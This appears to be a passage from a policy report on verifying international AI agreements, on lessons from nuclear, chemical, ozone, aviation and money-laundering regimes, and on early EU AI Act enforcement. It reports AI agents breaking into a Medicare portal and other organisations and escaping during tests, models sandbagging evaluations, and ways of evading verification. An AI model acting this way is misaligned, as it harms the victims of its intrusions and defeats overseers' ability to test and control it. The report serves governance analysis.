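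A third problem is that computation after the initial training can also make a model perform better. Developers improve a model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding good results, and a finished model can often do better if it uses more computation on each question. A threshold that counts only initial training misses both. Someone could also start from an open-weight model and need computation only for the improvements. A rule could count this later training as well, but much of it consists of generating answers, which may look a lot like serving customers.

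Checks on the content of the work could help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests scanning what users ask models and what the models produce for signs of banned research, and reviewing training data for banned methods. These checks would expose private conversations and trade secrets. They would also miss researchers who develop better algorithms on a small, secret set of chips, although they could make those algorithms harder to use at the largest sites.

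### What a data centre is running

Several technical proposals try to check a data centre's work without showing it to a rival. They differ in detail, but the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer records its training runs, including the code, data and successive versions of the model.
2. Devices at the data centre compute a hash of each record and send only the hashes to the other side. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record but doesn't reveal what the record contains.
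3. The other side later picks some hashes at random.
4. The developer sends the matching records to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. Computers there check the records against the hashes and rerun parts of the work.
5. The other side learns only whether the results match and whether the work followed the rules.

Power meters could provide a further check. If the chips used far more energy than the declared work should need, the developer would have to explain why.

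Only a few thousand random checks may be needed. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however many records there are. They propose devices that would hash all data passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world. They expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

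The devices would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the cables, but they would not prevent the run itself. Someone else would have to make sure nobody carried the results out on a disk. AI computations can also give slightly different outputs when repeated, which leaves some room to hide information. In a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists further questions about tapping the connections between chips, such as whether the optical signal would still be strong enough after a device splits it.

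Some parts of verification are more developed than others. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether a site's total power draw would reveal undeclared training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) goes further by using electrical measurements from Nvidia H200 chips, including some taken while training was hidden within ordinary use.

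*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) also describes a working demonstration of private checks. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that organisations could inspect each other's code and then run it on private data without revealing the data. Such checks can use confidential computing, a security feature already built into some leading AI chips. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

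Turning these parts into a system that rival states could trust is a much bigger job. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress review by Amodo, a firm that works on verification, which found that the algorithms had advanced significantly. But the review rated server security, network device installation and physical audits as not on track, and nobody had begun testing whether attackers could defeat the method for rerunning work.

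In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They thought some external devices might take only months to build, while new features inside chips would take years to spread. The proponents of Plan A expect their technology to be ready in one to two years. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. If these figures are roughly right, money is not the main obstacle.

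### What models can do and how companies use them

Developers usually let outside evaluators put questions to a model but not examine its weights (the trained parameters) or its training data. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that the model lacks one. The evaluators may not find the right prompt, or the developer may have trained the model to do well on known tests. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

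Secret tests and deeper access would help with some of this. Secrecy would protect both sides, since a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information. Evaluators could still only test models they knew about, and they would need proof that the model they tested is the one the company uses. Hashes of the weights could provide that proof.

Cloud providers could report who rents large amounts of computing power, which ownership records don't show. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, for instance, Epoch AI assigns them to the cloud company. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of what cloud providers supply as new, moderately effective and fairly intrusive. The reports would expose customers' business plans and would not cover developers with their own data centres. Customers could also avoid detection by renting through other companies or splitting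 their work among several providers.

Small-scale use is much harder to check. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal presumably needed far fewer, so most of these methods would not have detected it. OpenAI might have noticed it in its logs if a rule had required the company to monitor and report what its agents did in tests. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of effort.

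### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around these until engineers make substantial progress. The other three could start much sooner: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

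Whistleblowing works best against large projects. Suppose each employee who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance of at least one report that year is 87% with 200 such employees, but only 18% with 20. A state that chose loyal staff and threatened their families could make a report much less likely. A confidential channel for narrow reports would limit the secrets that get out, but it would need to protect the people who used it.

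Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission, and they may find sites that satellites miss. But proving a violation to other states may reveal an agency's sources, so a government that is convinced of one might still struggle to persuade others to impose penalties. Harack and colleagues don't expect spying to give reliable, continuous access to everything a rival's data centres compute. They also think methods that rely on staff are too unreliable to verify compliance with an agreement on their own, while Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about these methods.

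### Inspectors and trade secrets

AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could monitor a slowdown now by putting inspectors inside each other's AI companies. Both countries would have to expose secrets, but they could do without much of the verification technology that is still unfinished. Inspectors could read internal messages, code and logs of computer use, question staff and examine the hardware. Many companies already record much of this for their own purposes. Inspectors could also examine the jobs that use the most compute and measure how much later training improves a model, so they could enforce rules on development that a simple compute threshold would miss.

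Nobody has tried this at a frontier AI company on behalf of a rival government. A large training run would plausibly be hard to hide from people with so much access. A small group working away from the company's normal systems would be harder to catch, and a separate military project might never admit inspectors. The AI Frontiers plan relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity use to find projects outside the inspected companies, so it would also have trouble finding smaller sites.

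Verifying compliance would require large concessions. Chatham House, the British think tank, says that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. AI Frontiers replies that inspectors would change little because AI companies already leak so much through departing staff, spies and cyberattacks. That probably understates the difference between stealing some secrets and being allowed to read nearly everything. The leading company would lose the most from inspections, as its government would know.

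Better technology would make compliance easier to verify, but it wouldn't settle who gains from a deal. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Those terms might attract Beijing but could make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead could be unacceptable in Beijing.

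AI Frontiers suggests starting with human inspectors and using the slowdown to develop more sophisticated tools. But by the time the tools are ready, the inspectors would already have seen the secrets the tools were meant to protect. Whichever country is ahead therefore has a reason to wait for the tools, even if it wants a slowdown.

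## What past treaties and agencies achieved

States can sign a treaty, let inspectors in and still behave much as they would have without it. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure how often treaties achieve their aims. They found that treaties mostly do not, with an important exception in trade and finance.

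### The statistical evidence

*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) set out the method in advance. Studies qualified if they quantitatively measured how an international law had affected countries. The researchers focused on health but defined its causes broadly enough to include armed conflict, employment, pollution and trade. They found 24,096 records and kept 224 studies. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, which left 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

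Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Researchers found no measurable effect in the other five areas they studied: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour.

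The researchers tested four design features of treaties outside trade and finance, and only enforcement was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement here means a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific penalty. The transparency finding is evidence against any AI agreement that relies on transparency alone to restrain developers. It matters less for a scientific panel, which is supposed to inform governments rather than restrain them.

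Treaties from small negotiating groups also seem to have done better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from the date it came into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman and his colleagues think the negotiations themselves may change what governments do. Alternatively, governments may sign when they are about to change their policies anyway.

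### How far to trust the statistics

The 53 treaties are a tiny share of the roughly 250,000 in existence, and they are probably not typical, because researchers need public data, which is scarce for secret weapons programmes. A treaty can also have an effect that researchers miss because the available data are poor.

The researchers converted the results to Z-statistics so that they could compare very different outcomes. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. It is a better guide to how clearly an effect stands out than to how much good a treaty did. For example, if one treaty cuts a harm by 1%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and another cuts a harm by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, the first gets a Z of 5 and the second a Z of 2, although the second effect is 20 times as large.

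The hardest problem in judging a treaty's effect is working out what would have happened without it. Washington Monthly describes a finding that states that sign human rights treaties commit more abuses. The political scientist Yonatan Lupu thinks this probably reflects which states choose to sign. Chilton and Posner (2018) warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* that some studies may make the opposite mistake and credit treaties with improvements that were part of a long-term trend. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions even about a well-measured treaty, the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution.

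The result on enforcement has the same weakness. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to an AI treaty that the United States and China didn't intend to keep might only stop them from signing.

How well an organisation works can matter too. Böhmelt, in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, studied six international environmental bodies and the countries they served between 2008 and 2018. Fine-particle pollution in a country fell when the bodies active there performed better, but the predicted difference in pollution between the worst and best performance was only about 3%. Bodies with more money and more independence from their member states had better results. This gives some support to creating an AI body with its own budget and staff, though air pollution is a very different problem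 from an arms race.

Case histories can show how a treaty worked, which pooled statistics mostly can't. The table introduces six treaties that differ in what they control and how they punish cheating.

| Treaty or body | What it controls | How breaches come to light | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material | Inspections, intelligence | UN sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them |
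| OPCW | Chemical weapons | Inspections, evidence of attacks | Loss of rights, UN sanctions |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | Defectors, intelligence, outbreaks | Complaint to the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol | Gases that damage the ozone layer | Trade data, air samples | Trade restrictions |
| ICAO | Safety of civil aviation | Audits, accidents | Lost access to other states' airports |
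| FATF | Rules against money laundering | Reviews by other members | Public lists that deter banks |

### Nuclear weapons

The first plan to control nuclear weapons was much more ambitious than the IAEA. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and that no state be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. A supranational AI authority would run into a similar dispute with China, but China might have less reason to fear that a deal would keep it permanently behind, because the American lead in AI is now about six months, compared with four years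 in nuclear weapons.

States later agreed to a less demanding arrangement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons and the IAEA inspected the others. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections.

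That record may overstate the treaty's effect, because many members may never have wanted a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had mixed results or found no significant link. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that seemed equally likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. At those rates, about one member in five would try to get the bomb over 20 years, compared with three non-members in four. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so even this comparison could be misleading, but the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

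### Inspectors in Iran and Syria

For a while, inspections worked fairly well in Iran. Iranian whistleblowers exposed a secret programme, IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken the rules, and UN sanctions brought Iran into negotiations (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb so that other states would have time to react (Brundage, *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*).

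The Iran nuclear deal collapsed for political reasons. The United States left in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and by 2021 Iran was seriously restricting inspectors. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors have had almost no access since, apart from visits to the Bushehr power plant. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that the Cairo Agreement, an attempt to restart inspections, failed. Another war began in February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that it also damaged nuclear facilities.

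The IAEA therefore no longer knows where Iran's most dangerous material is. Its last estimate, from June 2025, was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* adds that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared 17 months earlier.

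Iran says the IAEA would pass secrets to the countries that attacked Iran. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi was not convinced that a war zone is too dangerous for inspectors, because they have kept working in Ukraine. An AI inspectorate could easily be suspected of leaking secrets too. A register of a country's largest data centres would also be a list of targets for anyone who wanted to bomb or hack them.

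In 2007, Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that IAEA inspectors did not know about. The next year, the agency received evidence that it might have been a reactor. Inspectors visited once and found traces of uranium, but Syria refused to let them back. In 2011, the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor and referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. The IAEA mostly inspects what states declare, so it relies on intelligence agencies to find the rest, and an AI inspectorate probably would too.

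### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that the IAEA succeeded because a nuclear bomb needs rare materials that leave detectable traces. They think nobody could contain AI in the same way because it is mostly software with countless uses. They also point out that Hiroshima had proved the danger of nuclear weapons, while in 2023 there was no hard evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. They would prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with an international scientific body to advise governments.

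Brundage thinks the comparison between nuclear material and computing power is better than its critics believe. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but TSMC alone makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

Brundage has the better argument about training the largest models, because training them requires a scarce physical product from very few suppliers. Afina and Lewis are right about what happens after training, because a stolen or published model can be copied, unlike enriched uranium. A bomb also needs a minimum amount of uranium, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. An agency modelled on the IAEA could therefore monitor the most advanced models but, as Toner warns, would struggle to contain older capabilities.

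The time available to respond may also be much shorter. Brundage says a dangerous change to an AI system, such as switching off a safety feature that was slowing down automated research, could conceivably take hours or even seconds. Detecting a breach within a month would be quick by nuclear standards but too late in that case. Even timely, trusted inspections may not keep the peace. When Brundage wrote about the attacks on Iran, hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, but its inspectors could not establish whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether it had.

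### Chemical and biological weapons

By July 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before and must now do so for AI. Üzümcü ran the OPCW for eight of the years it oversaw the destruction.

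The Chemical Weapons Convention gave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) strong powers. The OPCW regularly inspects declared sites, and any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another at 12 hours' notice. Members have been very reluctant to use that power, and none did in the treaty's first 25 years. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with states that haven't joined, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

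Syria and Russia broke the chemical weapons ban while they were members. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, but its forces later used chemical weapons again. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Russia supported Syria and blocked harsher measures in the Security Council, as Wasil describes.

In Russia's own case, the OPCW could do even less. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and it imposed sanctions. Other members had already voted Russia off the OPCW's governing council, but as of November 2024 the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council would have the same weakness.

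The destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles is a poor guide to whether states would give up advanced AI. By the 1990s the major powers had little military use for nerve gas, which was expensive to store and awkward to use against a well-equipped army. Frontier models, by contrast, are among their owners' most valuable assets. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for a narrow ban on something most governments don't want, such as models that help terrorists make weapons.

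The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a ban can fail without inspectors. After signing it, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that grew to tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Members negotiated over an inspection system for years, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

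Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet programme, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Small-scale uses of AI pose a similar problem, since a model that finds flaws in software can help either defenders or attackers. Updating the convention is also difficult. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Members would only need to clarify that it covers screening, but reaching consensus would be difficult in the current political climate.

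Voluntary codes can have even less effect. The World Health Organization has a voluntary code on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* found that, four years after the code's adoption, most of the people interviewed in four rich countries reported no significant policy changes because of it. The study explains this using three conditions for effective health treaties: states must have an interest in complying, the treaty must have some way to encourage compliance or punish breaches, and well-resourced groups must push for action.

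### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 met all three conditions. It has phased out about 98% of the substances that damage the ozone layer, and scientists expect the layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

The Vienna Convention of 1985 required states to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals, and the binding Montreal Protocol followed two years later, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains. Between the two agreements, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. This history is encouraging for Trager's plan to start with a modest standards body, but it also suggests that such a first step may not lead to binding rules unless alarming evidence appears.

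Several things helped the Montreal Protocol work. Few companies made the ozone-depleting gases, and the largest, DuPont, expected to profit from selling substitutes. Members restricted trade with states that stayed outside. A fund paid poorer countries to switch, and they got ten extra years to do it.

The protocol is also supranational in one respect. If members can't reach consensus on faster cuts to a gas that the treaty already covers, a two-thirds majority can impose the cuts even on members that voted against them. Countries that dislike supranational power have accepted a little of it, within a narrow technical field and after agreeing on the goal. An AI treaty could use the same approach to update its capability thresholds.

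Violations of the Montreal Protocol could be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas the treaty bans, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Among AI training runs, only the largest are anywhere near as easy to detect.

Like the chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol, AI has a small number of producers, and an AI treaty could use similar trade restrictions. The biggest difference is probably the lack of a substitute. A fridge works about as well with a different gas, but no safer product gives a government the military advantages it hopes to get from superintelligence. Narrower AI systems could still provide many of the medical and economic benefits. If researchers found a way to make powerful AI safe at little extra cost, an AI treaty would look much more like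 the Montreal Protocol.

### Aviation and money laundering

Wordliczek, in *It's time to set up a global regulatory regime for AI*, also proposes ICAO as the model for AI. ICAO's 193 members have very different political systems but all work with the same standards. He wants an AI body to be able to impose sanctions as well.

ICAO itself has few sanctions. A state that doesn't follow a standard can notify the organisation that its rules differ, and ICAO can't fine it or ground its planes. Most of the pressure to comply comes from countries with large markets. Since 1992 the United States has checked whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add new flights there. The European Union bans unsafe airlines. ICAO added its own audits of national regulators in 1999.

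The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. ICAO deserves only part of the credit for this 39-fold improvement, because engines, navigation and training also improved. Its shared standards probably helped spread those improvements to countries that would otherwise have adopted them later.

AI shares some features that made this possible. Rich countries could close their markets to unsafe developers, and most companies don't want their products to fail. But a foreign airline must land its planes where local officials can stop them, while a foreign model can reach its users through the internet. Plane crashes are also public, whereas the Australian government learned about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI eventually sent an email.

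The FATF depends even more on market pressure. Since 1989 it has grown from 16 members to 40. Its standards are not a treaty, so countries have no legal duty to follow them. Members review each other's laws and how well authorities apply them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" until they improve, and the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, go on a "black list".

Banks treat customers in listed countries as risky, so a listing can be costly even without official sanctions. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates tightened their controls and got off the list within about three years.

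This pressure has changed laws more than it has reduced crime. According to the FATF, the share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% a decade later. But the UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the money that criminals laundered, and the FATF still rates most countries' results as poor. Trager's proposed body could have the same trouble. It might easily confirm that a state requires safety tests but struggle to find out whether the tests make AI safer.

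The FATF's lists also work least well against powerful countries. For years the United States failed to meet the FATF's standard for identifying companies' real owners, but it never appeared on the grey list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put it on either list at the time. A similar list for AI would have the same weakness, unless chip suppliers and cloud companies reacted to a listing as nervously as banks do.

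### Adaptation in climate policy

Climate policy offers some evidence about adaptation as an alternative to international control. For years many environmentalists treated adaptation as a rival to cutting emissions, because they feared that discussing it would weaken the case for prevention. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice president, called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness".

That view became hard to defend once some warming was unavoidable and poor countries were asking for help with it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a global goal for adaptation alongside its limits on warming. Governments now generally treat limiting warming and adapting to it as complementary, because slower warming gives people more time to adapt and less to adapt to.

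Adaptation has saved many lives. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The country then built shelters and a warning system, and a cyclone of similar strength killed a few thousand in 2007. Bangladesh could do much of this without persuading any other country to change its behaviour. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect on 27 January 2026 according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*, made it harder for other countries to limit emissions but did not make Bangladesh's shelters less useful.

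But adaptation to climate change has been expensive and incomplete. The UN Environment Programme estimates that developing countries will need more than $300 billion a year for it by 2035, and in 2023 they received about $26 billion in public money from abroad. Shelters also can't save an island that ends up permanently under water.

The comparison between climate change and AI works best for misuse, where a longer adaptation buffer gives defenders more time to prepare, much as slower warming gives coastal towns more time to build. It works less well for loss of control, where there may be no equivalent of a cyclone shelter. Defenders may also get less warning with AI than with the climate, and attackers, unlike storms, will look for weak points in any defence.

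## The European Union as a working supranational regulator

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can regulate AI companies directly, whereas most earlier treaties and agencies had to work through governments. It can demand OpenAI's documents, test its models and fine it without permission from the United States or any of the EU's 27 member states. OpenAI could challenge a fine only in the EU's own courts. No other strictly supranational institution has this kind of legal power over frontier developers. But the Commission got most of this power on 2 August 2026, so there are only four months of enforcement to judge.

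### How the law treats frontier models

All providers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, inform the businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these large-scale harms.

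The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Mills 2026, *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*). This threshold is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, and exceeding it brings extra duties instead of a ban. A developer with 10,000 H100 chips would reach it in about a month. The three-month run on a leading supercomputer estimated earlier would use 150 times as many operations, so the threshold should cover every frontier model and many ordinary ones.

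A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can designate a smaller model, for instance because many businesses use it, and can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show that it complies in another way.

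The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces these rules. It can go through several steps:

1. It asks a company for documents and other information.
2. If the answers are not enough, it evaluates the model, with help from independent experts if it wants. The company has to provide access.
3. It orders the company to fix the problem, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.
4. It fines the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

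Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the Commission moved from asking questions to carrying out evaluations, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the limits on fines. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could pay at most €1.2 billion, or 3%. If it expected to earn more than that by releasing a model early, the fine would not stop it, even if it were sure to be fined. Companies that use AI in ways the Act bans, such as some kinds of social scoring, can pay up to 7%, a higher maximum than for failing to control a frontier model.

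An order to withdraw a model could hurt its developer much more than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year. A withdrawal order would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

| Date | What took effect |
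|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act itself, with most duties still to come |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers to investigate providers, order changes and impose fines |
| 10 August 2026 | Detailed procedures for evaluations and fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material |
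| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The August 2026 procedures, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, include rules on how a company must give access to a model and how it can respond to the Commission's findings. In the year before they took effect, frontier developers had legal duties but faced no penalty for ignoring them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, describes the AI Office's approach during that year as very cooperative.

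### Delays and simplifications

The last two dates in the table are later than the EU first planned. In June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said it might postpone parts of the Act if the technical standards were not ready, the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported. Technology companies wanted a delay, and the Trump administration had urged the EU to drop the code of practice. The Digital Omnibus law then postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for most systems and by a year for those built into products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says the delay was meant to allow time for standards and other support.

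The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The code of practice came out only weeks before those duties began, but it at least gave companies something to follow. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. This moved some power from national regulators to Brussels, although the law was meant to simplify the rules.

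The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to application and did not need the consent of every member state. Few treaties could change that fast. But this flexibility also makes it easier for companies to lobby for weaker rules, and they may put off compliance if they expect another delay. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) criticizes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation that makes the regulatory environment less stable.

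### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August 2026. One set, on safety and security, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, according to Virkkunen in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies according to Virkkunen and more than 30 according to Mondaq.

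By then, that summer's incidents had given the Office a much harder case. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia had no such early notice of the Medicare breach. The Act's reporting duty may have helped, but both companies were about to go public anyway.

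The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. It sent formal requests in October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) says the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how each developer had changed its risk assessments. The answers arrived on 24 November.

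In early December the Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, it was still assessing the replies. It had not fined anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. More than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. That is not especially slow for a legal investigation, but it is more than half the time a frontier capability takes to reach open-weight models.

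The Office's size may be part of the reason. Soares reports that in July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That is about four safety specialists for each company that received the safety questions. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

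The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Brundage, who compared AI with nuclear material. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue a formal alert about a risk, and a third of its members can ask the Office to demand information from a company, although the Office may refuse. The UN's scientific panel has no regulator to alert. In October, the EU panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

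People inside AI companies can report violations through a secure channel that lets them stay anonymous. These whistleblowers may be the only source of information about a model that a company never releases. Members of the public have a separate complaint form, but it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. If an escaped agent attacks a company that doesn't use the underlying model, that company seems to have no dedicated channel for complaints.

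### Does the Act cover rogue AI?

Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the Act is enough to deal with rogue AI. Her case is reasonable on paper, because loss of control is one of the risks developers must assess and reduce. The questions the Office sent in August also covered security, which she said includes whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The main legal objection is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both companies' models escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt when it revealed the inquiry.

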